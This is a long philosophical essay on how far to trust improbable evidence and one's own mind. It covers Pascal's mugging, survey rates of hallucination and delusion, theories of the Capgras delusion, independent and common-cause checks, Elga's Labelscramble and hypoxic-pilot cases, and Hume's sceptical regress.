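In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), the blogger komponisto thinks people worry too much about overconfidence and too little about singling out a hypothesis without good reason. Komponisto argues that the probability that a model is wrong is itself a belief, so it needs evidence like any other. If past scientists were wrong, in this view, people should find out why, correct the mistake and then trust the improved science more. Komponisto is partly right, but Ord and colleagues do have evidence for their estimate of P(not A), from retraction rates and the collider analysis. Correcting old mistakes also gives little protection against new kinds. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was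 between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it, and he could not have found the mistake by checking his arithmetic. The demand for evidence is a stronger objection to estimates of P(X|not A), for which Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use.

The mugger can try to claim a larger share of the probability by naming five dollars as the price. This is good evidence that the price is five dollars rather than one of the other 999,999 sums, just as a newspaper report is good evidence that a particular lottery ticket won. It is much weaker evidence that there is any spell at all, because con artists name prices too.

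The rule that probabilities must sum to 1 does not prove that the mugger's story is as improbable as one in a googolplex. If we list a googolplex of rival stories, each with a different number of lives saved, their average probability must be that low. But the mugger's story may be much more probable than average, because a googolplex has a short name, and anyone describing an enormous number is far more likely to choose it than a nameless number close to it. A prior that low needs a further reason, such as the leverage penalty, which makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to how many others the agent could affect if it were true.

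### Suspecting the prior as well as the evidence

Yudkowsky thinks he would respond differently from the man who ignores the fiery hole in the sky. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he imagines first refusing the mugger because the offer is almost infinitely improbable. When the sky opens, he hands over the five dollars and offers to listen carefully to the mugger's explanation of why Yudkowsky's prior was wrong.

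Yudkowsky considers a hypothesis with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten billion to one. A mechanical calculation gives a posterior of 10⁻⁹⁰. But if the prior is good, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, and evidence that strong turns up for a false hypothesis, chosen in advance, at most once in ten billion trials. So a person who meets such evidence should suspect that it is weaker than it looks, or that the prior was far too low. He calls raising the prior in this way a "super-update".

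He admits that he has not fully specified how this would work. One way to model it is to assign a small probability, in advance, to having miscalculated the prior. Suppose the calculated prior is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the prior should have been one in a million. The overall prior is then about 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. Evidence favouring the hypothesis by ten billion to one turns this into odds of ten to one in favour, or a probability of about 91 per cent. By ordinary use of Bayes's theorem, the probability of a miscalculation also rises from 0.1 per cent to about 91 per cent, so the agent drops the original prior.

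The one-in-a-million figure plays the same role as P(X|not A) in the collider case, and it is just as hard to justify. If the corrected prior were 10⁻⁵⁰, the same evidence would make hardly any difference.

The mugger asks Yudkowsky to imagine the sky opening, and Yudkowsky agrees that he would then take the offer seriously. The mugger argues that Yudkowsky's present probability therefore cannot be as tiny as he says, and that, multiplied by the lives at stake, it should make him pay now, even though the sky has not opened. Yudkowsky refuses to revise his prior on imagined evidence, and accepts that this makes him logically incoherent. He compares himself to someone who gives a mathematical statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, then sees an intermediate step and raises it to 91 per cent. The statement followed from the axioms all along, but a person with limited time cannot work out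 every consequence of what they believe, and may have to see the step before they can use it.

Another reason to treat real and imagined evidence differently is that anyone can imagine the sky opening in support of each of the million wizards' prices, but nobody can raise the probability of all of them. If the sky really opens after a stranger asks for five dollars, it supports that price and not the others.

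This still does not fully answer the mugger. In the model above, the agent gave the hypothesis a probability of one in a billion before seeing any evidence, and a billionth of a googolplex of lives is still an unimaginable number. The agent is coherent, but if he simply maximises expected utility, he would pay at once. Yudkowsky avoids this only by leaving the possibility of a miscalculation out of his sums until real evidence forces him to consider it.

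The other difficulty is that the agent might have hallucinated the evidence, or a trickster might have staged it. The likelihood ratio can be ten billion to one only if the false-report probability, e, is no more than about one in ten billion, and that is very optimistic for a vision in an alley. The bound p/(p + e) applies to a revised prior as it does to any other:

| False-report probability (e) | Highest posterior, fixed prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Highest posterior, allowing for a miscalculated prior |
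|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10⁻⁹⁴ | 0.1 per cent |
| One in a billion | 10⁻⁹¹ | 50 per cent |
| One in a trillion | 10⁻⁸⁸ | 99.9 per cent |

If e is one in a million, the mugger's story is still 99.9 per cent likely to be false after the sky appears to burn, and the probability that the prior was miscalculated rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A hallucination or a trick can explain the experience without any mistake in the prior. Yudkowsky imagines quickly admitting that he was wrong, but that would be premature after a single vision.

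His proposal still helps. An agent who allows for a miscalculation has a reason to look for better evidence, because making e smaller could change the answer, whereas an agent with a fixed prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could spend a lifetime ruling out errors without the hypothesis becoming worth considering. Yudkowsky also warns against always doubting the evidence and never the prior. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million prior without question and then finds a clever reason to dismiss all evidence against it can never learn that something unusual has happened to them.

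The opposite danger is that the fault that produced the vision may also affect the agent's second thoughts about the prior. A deluded person may feel that their old doubts were naive and mistake that feeling for the discovery of a real error. In Yudkowsky's story, people in a nearby street scream when the sky opens, which suggests that they can see it too. Real screams would make a private hallucination much less likely, but a mind that can invent a burning sky may be able to invent the screams as well.

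## How often do minds malfunction, and what checks reveal it?

In Yudkowsky's story, the strength of the screams as evidence depends on how often people hallucinate, and on how often a single fault produces both a false sight and the sounds that seem to confirm it.

### How common hallucinations and delusions are

McGrath, Saha and colleagues (2015), in *Psychotic Experiences in the General Population*, analysed interviews with 31,261 adults in 18 countries. Interviewers visited people at home and asked about two kinds of hallucination (visions and voices) and four kinds of delusion, such as the belief that an outside force was controlling one's mind. They did not count experiences people had while dreaming, half asleep, drunk or on drugs. McGrath and colleagues also left out 140 people who showed signs of a psychotic illness or mania, or who had taken antipsychotic drugs for their symptoms.

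Even so, 5.8 per cent of the adults had had at least one such experience in their lives, and 2.0 per cent had had one in the past year. Hallucinations (5.2 per cent) were much more common than delusions (1.3 per cent). About a third of those who reported any such experience had had only one episode. The lifetime rate ran from 1.0 per cent in Romania to 14.9 per cent in São Paulo, so it is hard to give a single rate for humans.

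Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they count more kinds of experience. In *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population*, Linszen, de Boer and colleagues (2022) report that 80.1 per cent of the 10,448 people who filled in a Dutch online questionnaire called "Do I see ghosts?" had hallucinated at some time. But the researchers defined a hallucination as any perception without an external source, and people who had hallucinated were probably keener to take part. In *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, a survey of Canadian doctors in training, 56.7 per cent reported some psychotic-like experience in the previous three months. Most of these were suspicions, such as a feeling that some people are not what they seem, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors reported abnormal perceptions. Questionnaires also produce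 many false positives. *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review* (Staines, Healy and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison in which clinical interviews confirmed only about 27 per cent of the positive results from one questionnaire.

The false-report probability, e, covers only errors and tricks that produce one particular experience, so none of these rates measures it. About half of the Dutch respondents who had seen something unreal in the past month described shadows. To estimate e, someone who sees an angel with a message needs to know how often people hallucinate that in particular.

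As a rough calculation, suppose 2 per cent of adults have one hallucination a year. An adult's chance of having one on any given night is then about 1 in 18,000. If 1 in 1,000 hallucinations is of an angel with a message (an invented figure), the chance of hallucinating one tonight is about 1 in 18 million. That is far below 2 per cent, but about 55,000 times greater than a prior of one in a trillion that a real angel will come tonight.

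Malfunctions produce some themes more often than others, just as false lottery reports name ticket number 1 more often than most tickets, so it would be a mistake to keep dividing like this for every detail of the angel's robe. The most common delusions in the Dutch survey were of persecution, of special messages in ordinary events, and of grandeur. About 8 per cent of the people who had recently heard unreal sounds had received commands from them. We should therefore divide by less when a voice tells someone they have been chosen for a great task than when it recites an arbitrary 30-digit number.

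The general rate is therefore a rough upper limit on the part of e that comes from hallucination and delusion in people who are awake and sober. It doesn't cover deception by con artists, and the figure should be higher for anyone who has a fever or hasn't slept for three nights. It may also miss some hallucinations, because McGrath's interviewers asked about voices "that other people said did not exist", and someone who had never been told a voice wasn't real would have had no reason to say yes.

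### Can a deluded person tell?

A person whose mind is malfunctioning may not notice. Psychiatrists call a patient's awareness of being ill *insight*, and *Insight in schizophrenia is associated with psychoeducation and social support* cites an estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of people with schizophrenia lack it in some respect. If the same share of deluded people feel perfectly sane, and nearly all sane people do, then feeling sane is only 1.25 to 2 times as probable in a sane person as in a deluded one, which makes it very weak evidence of sanity.

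A passing hallucination may be easier to recognise. In the Dutch survey, only about one in ten people with recent visual or auditory hallucinations was nearly or fully convinced that the hallucinations were real. But people who never doubted what they saw or heard are unlikely to have reported it as a hallucination, so the true share is probably higher.

People who lack insight into their own mental illness may still recognise mental illness in others. In *Awareness of Own and Others' Schizophrenic Illness*, Startup (1997) gave 28 outpatients with schizophrenia eight short descriptions of imaginary people and asked how likely each was to be mentally ill. Patients with poor insight into their own illness and those with good insight could both tell psychotic symptoms from normal thoughts and behaviour. Neither group's opinions differed significantly from those of healthy volunteers or mental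 health professionals. Startup concluded that recognising the illness in others is independent of recognising it in oneself.

If so, a worried person could write out their own case as if it were a stranger's and judge that. But 28 patients in two groups are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and other results are less encouraging. In *Use of psychopathology vignettes by patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder* (1993), some patients with poor insight did not recognize hallucinations and suspiciousness as signs of mental illness. *I am sane but he is mad* (2013) compared 44 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 23 healthy people, using some stories about "you" and others about a third person. The patients were less likely than the healthy people to call the third person ill, and those with lower insight tended to judge others as they judged themselves. Someone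 who does that would gain nothing from treating their own case as a stranger's.

### Odd experiences or faulty reasoning?

Whether someone could reason their way out of a delusion depends on which part of the mind has failed. Much of the debate concerns the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. A familiar face normally produces a small emotional response, which researchers can measure through the skin. Capgras patients lack this response, so a man may see a woman who looks exactly like his wife and feel nothing.

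According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion*, one-factor theorists such as the psychologist Brendan Maher see a delusion as a reasonable hypothesis given how strange the patient's experience is, so nothing else need be wrong. Two-factor theorists think the patient must also have some bias or deficit in reasoning, because the experience alone would not lead a healthy mind to such a conclusion.

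In *Bayes for Schizophrenics*, Scott Alexander sets out two versions of the two-factor theory in terms of probability. Max Coltheart and colleagues suppose that the husband starts with a 1 per cent probability that the woman is an impostor, and that feeling nothing is 1,000 times more likely with an impostor than with his wife. Feeling nothing then raises the probability of an impostor to about 91 per cent. A healthy man would soon change his mind, because the woman knows his wife's secrets and her email password. In this version, the second fault prevents the husband from learning from such evidence.

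Ryan McKay objects that 1 per cent is an absurdly high prior for the hypothesis that one's wife is an impostor. If the prior were one in a billion, the missing feeling would raise the probability to only about one in a million. McKay suggests that the second fault is a failure to use priors at all, so that the patient chooses whichever explanation best fits the evidence, however improbable it was to begin with.

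Alexander prefers McKay's version, partly because some people with damage to a different area of the brain lose the same emotional response and never suspect an impostor. This is good evidence that losing the response is not enough to cause the delusion, but it is not decisive, because the skin response is only a rough measure of what a person feels and the two groups may have different experiences. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes the two-factor account as probably the current orthodoxy, although Sullivan-Bissett, who co-wrote it, thinks the one-factor account should be the default.

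Someone who sees an angel but whose reasoning still works can remember that hallucinations are more common than angels, and conclude that the angel is probably unreal. If McKay is right about delusions, a deluded person fails to take this difference into account, which would have protected them from the mistake.

Checks would then fail too, because the person could always add to the story. Alexander met an extremely anxious patient who believed the CIA was after her. His mentor warned him not to argue, because she would conclude that he was part of the plot. The larger conspiracy would explain both her fear and his denial, and its improbability would not count against it. Alexander is puzzled that Capgras patients do not accept brain damage as the explanation, since it accounts for the missing feeling as well as an impostor does.

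### One man's list of explanations

A man who had a sudden medical episode later posted online the notes he wrote the next morning, while it was still affecting him. He had temporarily lost his short-term memory and sense of time, and he felt no emotions. In the notes, he listed three possibilities. He might be deluded, and the people around him might really be trying to help. Some outside being might be deceiving him and controlling the people around him. Or he and everyone else might be living in an illusion that was not aimed at him in particular.

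Some of his reasoning was very good. He saw that other people would behave consistently in all three cases, so he could not use their consistency to work out which was true. He noticed that he felt perfectly rational, remembered that human beings never are, and took the feeling as a sign that something was wrong. He also remembered once wanting to be purely rational, and he took getting exactly what he had wished for as evidence of delusion. He concluded that he needed a brain scan.

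He nevertheless took deliberate deception as his working assumption, because it made the most intuitive sense. He knew that his symptoms closely matched what he had read about delusions, but thought they were consistent with deception too. When he found it hard to write, he wondered whether he was under attack. Observations don't support a theory that would fit any observation, and an ordinary illness had a far higher prior. This looks like the neglect of priors that McKay describes, though one man's notes cannot establish a theory, and nobody ever diagnosed him.

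The notes record no violence, but his reasoning was still dangerous. He suspected a stroke, for which every hour matters, yet more than twelve hours after the episode he was considering whether brain damage might have improved him. He was also debating whether to cooperate with or resist whoever he assumed was deceiving him. If he had acted on that assumption, he would have had a reason to distrust anyone who tried to get him to a hospital. He did let a friend read the notes, and he later discussed the episode with an aunt who was a psychologist. He recovered, but he had no health insurance and could not easily afford a scan, so he did not find out whether it had been a stroke or a dissociative episode, a temporary sense of being cut off from oneself.

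### What repeated checks can achieve

Suppose that the prior probability of a hypothesis is one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². A person makes several checks, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly confirming the hypothesis if it is false. If the checks are independent, so that one mistake makes the others no more likely, the chance that all k of them are wrong is

e = (10⁻³)ᵏ = 10⁻³ᵏ

Two ordinary checks bring e down to one in a million, and five bring it down to 10⁻¹⁵, which is a thousand times smaller than the prior. If all five checks confirm the hypothesis, and would certainly have done so if it were true, its probability is about 99.9 per cent.

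Now suppose that there is also a *common-cause error*, a single fault that makes all the checks fail together. The person may be so deluded that they imagine every confirmation, or one con artist may have arranged them all. If the probability of this is c, then

e ≈ c + 10⁻³ᵏ

More checks reduce the second term but not the first, so e cannot fall below c. The table uses c = 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million) and the same prior of 10⁻¹².

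| Checks that all confirm | Highest posterior, fully independent checks | Highest posterior, with a common-cause error of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 11,000 |
| 4 | 50 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 99.9 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | Practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |

If a common cause can make every check wrong, the hypothesis is still almost certainly false after a hundred confirmations. The first two or three checks provide nearly all the useful evidence. After five confirmations, a common cause is about ten million times more likely than five separate mistakes, so a sixth check of the same kind adds almost nothing. The person should look for a check that the common cause would not affect.

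A c of 10⁻⁸ is probably too low, which favours the hypothesis. McGrath and colleagues found that 1.3 per cent of adults had ever had a delusional experience. For c to be as low as 10⁻⁸ over a lifetime, fewer than one in a million of the adults with delusional experiences could have had this delusion along with a full set of imaginary confirmations. For the hypothesis to have even odds, c would have to be 10,000 times smaller still.

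Their figures also show that mental faults are far from independent, so hearing the angel speak is a poor check on having seen it. Some 3.8 per cent of adults had had visual hallucinations, 2.5 per cent had heard voices, and 5.2 per cent had had at least one of the two, so about 1.1 per cent must have had both. Around 29 per cent of the people who had seen things had therefore also heard voices, compared with 2.5 per cent of adults in general. These are lifetime figures, and some people may be more willing to report such things, so the figures do not give the chance that a hallucinated angel will also speak. But multiplying the two rates as if they were independent would underestimate how many people have had both by a factor of more than ten. Linszen and colleagues likewise found that 47.6 per cent of people with hallucinations in the past month had had them in two or more senses, though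 not necessarily at the same moment.

### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

Someone who suspects they are hallucinating can ask a friend, who is unlikely to have the same hallucination. This check works best if the friend doesn't know what answer to expect. "What can you see over there?" is a better question than "Can you see the angel?", because a friend might say yes to the second out of kindness. Asking several friends in the same room is less useful for detecting a conjuror's trick, since the same trick can fool all of them.

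Other people are much less help against a settled delusion. The Conversation recounts a study in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three men who each believed he was Jesus. They lived close together for months, but each kept his belief and explained away the other two men's claims. One decided that one companion was a liar and the other an angel. The same fault that produced each man's belief helped him dismiss the two people who contradicted it.

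A person's expectations or fever don't affect a camera, so it can show an empty room where the person saw an angel. But somebody still has to look at the picture and may misread it, and a con artist may have had access to the camera. A medical test examines the person instead. A scan that showed a stroke would make a malfunction far more probable, but a normal scan would be much weaker evidence against one, since researchers have not yet identified the biological basis of some delusions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

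A written record protects against changes in memory if the person makes it early enough. Someone who guesses a 30-digit number could leave a sealed copy with a lawyer before the draw, which would guard against misremembering the guess but not against a prankster or a misreading. Notes made during an episode may be full of its errors, but they can still be useful afterwards. The man who listed three possibilities reread his notes several times after he recovered, and could then judge his earlier reasoning.

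Waiting helps if the fault is likely to pass. According to Staines and colleagues, psychotic experiences are transient for about 80 per cent of the people who have them. If one fault in five persists, waiting alone makes e only about five times smaller, whereas an independent check of the kind in the table makes it a thousand times smaller. Waiting is more useful when combined with the other checks, because a friend's answer, a photograph or a page of notes is more trustworthy if the person reviews it again after the fever has gone and they have slept.

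Checks such as asking a friend whether they also see an angel are better at exposing a malfunction than at confirming a miracle. Someone who imagines an angel may well imagine a friend who sees it too, but is less likely to imagine a friend who sees nothing. A friend's denial is therefore harder to blame on the same malfunction, and the person should take it seriously. A friend's confirmation still reaches the person through their own eyes, ears and memory, and nobody has shown that all of these fail together as rarely as once in a trillion times.

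## Can one coherently conclude that one's own mind is at fault?

A person who suspects that their mind is at fault has to use that same mind to judge whether it is. If they trust the evidence of a fault, they are relying on a faculty they think is broken. If they distrust the evidence, they lose their reason to suspect a fault, and with it their reason for the distrust. Roush (2017), in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, notes that nothing is logically wrong with doubting someone else's competence to judge. The problem arises when people doubt their own. If both reactions were self-defeating, it would be pointless to advise anyone to consider whether they were hallucinating, because nobody could consistently conclude that they were.

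### The pill bottle

The philosopher Adam Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, tests this reasoning with an imaginary drug. A woman swallows a pill, fairly certain that it is aspirin, and then reads the label on the bottle. It describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles. If she believes she has not taken Labelscramble, she has no reason to doubt her eyes, so she should believe the label and conclude that she has taken it. If she believes she has taken it, the text she saw was random, so she has no reason to think the pill was anything but aspirin.

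Elga's solution uses Bayes's theorem. Let L mean that she took Labelscramble, and let E mean that she seems to see this label. Her confidence in L should depend on how probable E was, before she looked, under each possible explanation. She can compare those probabilities without assuming that her eyes are working now. The result depends on what else might have gone wrong, so Elga works through three versions of the case.

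In the simplest version, she was certain beforehand that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, that the bottle's label was accurate, and that her eyes never failed without a hallucinogen. She could therefore see this label only if she had taken the drug. In symbols, P(E and not L) = 0, so P(L|E) = 1, and she should be certain that she took it. This is true even if the experience was very unlikely. If the chance that the bottle contained Labelscramble was one in a million, and one hallucinated label in 10,000 describes Labelscramble, she had a one in ten billion chance of taking the drug and then seeing this label, but no chance of seeing it without the drug.

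Her perception is both faulty and correct, since the drug has produced random text that happens to be true. Her conclusion sounds unstable because people don't expect that combination. A clock that shows random times may also be right by luck, but nobody could learn the time from it, because it is as likely to show 8:17 at noon as at 8:17. She can learn from the label, however, because she could not have seen it without taking the drug.

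Nobody is certain that only one thing could go wrong. In the second version, the woman initially assigns a small probability to each of many faults. The bottle may contain Labelscramble or another hallucinogen, someone may have put the wrong label on it, or her eyes may be failing. These faults are about equally probable, and each is about equally likely to make her see this label. If there are k of them, each has a probability of about 1/k after she sees it.

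Suppose there are 20 possible faults, one of which is having taken Labelscramble, and each has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance that something is wrong begins at 0.2 per cent. Each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making her see this label, and if nothing is wrong the chance of seeing it is one in a billion. Once she has seen it, the probability that something is wrong is 99.95 per cent, but the probability that she took Labelscramble is only 5 per cent. She should therefore be almost certain that something is wrong while thinking that she probably has not taken Labelscramble. Even if she disbelieves the label, she still has reason to doubt what she saw, because she would hardly ever see such a label if nothing were wrong.

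Someone who sees an angel may be in the same position. Suppose again that the prior probability of a real angel is one in a trillion and the probability of a false report is one in a million. If ten kinds of error and trickery account equally for that one in a million, each has a probability of about 10 per cent after the vision. The person may consider fever, drugs, pranksters and the rest in turn and reject each as unlikely. Concluding that the angel is real would be a serious mistake, because the probability that one of the ten explanations is correct is still 99.9999 per cent.

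In the third version, a wrong label always belongs to a real drug, chosen at random. Labelscramble instead makes people see 100 random characters, which are almost always gibberish. If there are 10,000 drugs, a wrong label has a 1 in 10,000 chance of describing Labelscramble. If the characters are letters and spaces, the chance that 100 random ones spell out any particular text is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. A clear description of Labelscramble is therefore almost conclusive evidence that she has not taken it, though it is still strong evidence that something is wrong. Elga makes a similar comparison for Boltzmann brains, conscious configurations of matter that form by random fluctuation.

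Labelscramble affects only what people see on pill bottles, and Elga assumes that the woman reasons perfectly. Many real malfunctions also affect reasoning, so a person may make a mistake in the calculation that should reveal the fault.

### A pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers who study faulty reasoning often use the example of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. Hypoxia can make pilots feel more relaxed and confident than usual, and some have crashed as a result. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) imagines a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga thinks she should become much less confident that she has enough fuel, even if hypoxia has not affected her and her calculation was flawless.

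The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version with figures. The pilot, Aisha, knows that, given her gauges and maps, the probability that she has enough fuel is either 99 per cent or 1 per cent. She correctly calculates that it is 99 per cent. But pilots who do this kind of calculation at her altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time.

Aisha's altitude is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how reliable her reasoning is, not about how much fuel is in the tank. Someone on the ground with the same readings could ignore it. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this kind of evidence with an updated weather forecast. A new forecast may give someone a reason to stop expecting sunshine without suggesting that they were unreasonable to expect it before. Aisha's altitude gives her a reason to wonder whether her conclusion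 was ever reasonable.

### Matching confidence to reliability

Christensen and, in his early work, Elga think Aisha's confidence should fall to match her expected reliability. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga proposed a similar rule for people who disagree. Each should be as confident of being right as they would have been before working on the question, had they known only the circumstances of the disagreement. *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* (Knoks 2021) describes two friends who have split restaurant bills for years. One works out that each owes 43 dollars, and the other says 45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, so neither should now be confident of their own figure.

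Under the rule, the probability that Aisha has enough fuel is 50 per cent. If hypoxia instead affected only three in ten pilots at her altitude, and those pilots did no better than chance while the rest always calculated correctly, her confidence should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 84 per cent.

Aisha has to estimate her reliability without using her own calculation. Otherwise she could argue that the readings show she has enough fuel, that she reached this answer, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. A pilot who had made a mistake could argue the same way and feel just as sure.

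Pilots who follow the rule will also be more accurate on average. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the difference between a person's confidence in a statement and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false, so a lower score is more accurate. Pilots at Aisha's altitude who stay 99 per cent confident of their answers score about 0.49 on average, because half of them are wrong. Those who drop to 50 per cent all score 0.25. Aisha calculated correctly, so she would probably have scored better still by ignoring the altitude, but she has no way of knowing that.

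If pilots at this altitude reached the correct conclusion only one time in ten, Aisha could treat her calculation like a compass that points south, and be about 90 per cent confident of the opposite answer. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. Reversing the answer works if the fault affects only the calculation, but not if it affects whatever final opinion Aisha reaches, because the reversed answer would then be her final opinion and would probably be wrong too. In that case, her only stable position is to give both answers about the same probability.

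Coherence therefore limits how mistaken people can think they are. Someone who holds a hundred beliefs, each with more than 50 per cent confidence, can be sure that some are false but must expect fewer than fifty to be.

Egan and Elga prove limits of this general kind and conclude that it is never rational to believe oneself an "anti-expert". Bommarito (2010) replies in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that this belief can make real people more rational. This is plausible for anyone who cannot drop an opinion just by noticing that it is probably false. A man who cannot stop feeling that his neighbours are spying on him may be safer if he believes that his judgments about them are usually wrong.

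### Following the evidence about the fuel

The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Aisha should stay confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument starts from the fact that Aisha still has all her original evidence. Suppose the readings logically entail that Aisha has enough fuel. They still entail it after she looks at the altimeter. A rational person believes what their evidence entails, so if rationality required Aisha to lower her confidence, it would require her to break one of its own rules.

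Adding an exception for hypoxia does not solve the problem, because Aisha could also have reason to doubt that she had applied the exception correctly. That would call for another exception, and so on. The series could end with a rule that she must follow however much she doubts her own reasoning. But Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if there can be such a rule, we should not treat the original rule, to believe what the evidence supports, as one from the start.

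This is the best objection to matching confidence to reliability. A related objection is that the policy can undermine itself. If equally good philosophers disagree about it, a person who follows it should become less confident that it is right, and may then wonder whether to keep following it. Elga responded that the policy should not apply to itself. Christensen thinks people should follow it even while they doubt it, and Knoks uses a formal model to argue that this advice is consistent. Christensen's answer seems good enough for a pilot, who can decide to double-check her fuel without being certain of a theory of rationality.

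On the view of Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, Aisha should keep two opinions separate. She should be confident that she has enough fuel, because her readings support that. Because of her altitude, she should also believe that her readings may well not support it. This takes account of all her evidence, but the combination is strange.

The philosopher Sophie Horowitz shows how strange it is to stay confident of an answer while doubting the reasoning behind it by imagining that the situation repeats. Suppose Aisha makes ten such calculations on ten flights and never finds out whether her answers were right. Because she stays confident of each one, she believes she got all ten right. A pilot who was right half the time would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts. Aisha could therefore conclude that high altitude does not affect her, without having checked any of her answers.

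A defender can reply that it is sometimes reasonable to be more confident of something than one thinks is reasonable. In an example from Timothy Williamson, Chloe looks at a clock with no marks on its face. The minute hand is at 20 minutes past, but she cannot see its position exactly. Suppose it is reasonable for her to be 40 per cent confident of the hand's true position, 20 per cent confident of each position next to it, and 10 per cent confident of each position two minutes away. Chloe is therefore 40 per cent confident that the hand is at 20. But she knows that if it is at 19, she ought to be only 20 per cent confident of 20. When she averages over the hand's possible positions, she expects the reasonable confidence in 20 to be just 26 per cent.

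Chloe can explain this difference because, in this example, 40 per cent is the most confidence anyone could reasonably have in a single position, so any uncertainty about what is reasonable can only lower the average. Aisha cannot explain away her doubts in this way. As far as she can tell, her calculation is no better than a guess, so the clock does not justify her staying confident.

Matching confidence to reliability is therefore the better policy for someone who has to act. Aisha would be reckless to set off across the Pacific with passengers, even if her readings do support her answer. She could descend, recover and redo the calculation, or read her figures to someone on the ground. She could also have planned before take-off to distrust any calculation she made at that altitude. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield analyses such cases by asking which plans are best to make in advance.

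### Hume's endless doubts

Aisha knows how often pilots at her altitude go wrong, but she might also doubt that figure, or her ability to use it. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a chapter of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that such doubts have no natural end. People make mistakes even in mathematics, where the rules are infallible, so he thought they should consider how often they have been right in the past. But their estimate of their own reliability is also fallible, so Hume says reason requires them to judge that estimate too, then the new judgment, and so on forever. He thought each step must weaken the original belief, until the result was "a total extinction of belief and evidence". In his view, people keep their beliefs only because human nature prevents them from following the argument to its end.

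In *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican (2018) applies the argument to someone who will lose 1,000 dollars if they solve a quadratic equation wrongly. They have solved 95 per cent of such equations correctly, so insurance against a mistake is worth up to 50 dollars to them. Hume's advice is sensible up to this point. But suppose the person then doubts the 95 per cent figure, rechecks the records and gets 97 per cent. Checking the estimate has made them more confident rather than less. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid had made this objection, saying that a favourable verdict on a judgment ought to strengthen it.

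Uncertainty about one's reliability does not in itself lower one's confidence. If the person thinks their reliability is equally likely to be 90 or 100 per cent, the probability that they solved the equation correctly is still 95 per cent. Doubt raised the one-in-a-billion risk in Ord and colleagues' example because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower, whereas an estimate of 95 per cent can easily be too high or too low.

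Even if every doubt did reduce confidence, some belief could survive. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) point out in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that Hume was wrong to say that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions. Suppose a belief begins at 100 per cent, the first doubt takes away 5 percentage points, and each later doubt takes away half as much as the one before. The total loss is 10 points, so confidence never falls below 90 per cent. If each doubt instead took away 5 per cent of whatever was left, confidence would shrink towards zero, with less than 1 per cent remaining after a hundred doubts. The size of the reductions depends on the case, and Hume gives no reason to think that they would always be large enough to destroy the belief.

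Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of a message passed along a line of people, which becomes less trustworthy each time someone repeats it. Rechecking an answer can be more like asking another witness, who may support what the first one said.

Millican objects that reason does not oblige anyone to keep adding levels of doubt. A further level is useful only if there is some evidence to consider at that level. Suppose the person finds that their past estimates of their own reliability have usually been three percentage points too high. They should lower their confidence from 95 to 92 per cent and be willing to pay up to 80 dollars for the insurance, though they have no reason to change their solution to the equation. But hardly anyone has a record of how well they make such corrections, so there is rarely any evidence to consider at the next level. People are also worse at very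 abstract reflection than at algebra they have practised. Endless doubt therefore does badly by Hume's standard of judging reasoning by its past success.

The article *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Millican says most recent writers have been more sympathetic to it. But Hume left it out of his *Enquiry* nine years later, and Millican suspects he had noticed the mistake.

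### Where doubt can stop

Someone who worries that their mind is malfunctioning needs some evidence of a fault, such as being at high altitude, having a fever or going several nights without sleep. They should then doubt the judgments that this fault could affect, but they do not have to doubt everything. To doubt everything, they would have to use their reasoning to conclude that none of it could be trusted.

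In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga argues that people must sometimes stand by their considered judgments even when they know that chance helped to produce them. He imagines twins, Jack and Jill, whose parents tossed a coin to decide which treatment each baby would receive. Jill's treatment makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and Jack's makes them seem less so. When Jill finds out, she should check whether the treatment has led her to break her own standards of reasoning. But once she has allowed for that, she will still have some opinion about God, and the coin will have influenced it. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while believing that a coin toss had shaped it, Jill could never reasonably accept that the toss had happened, even after watching a video of it.

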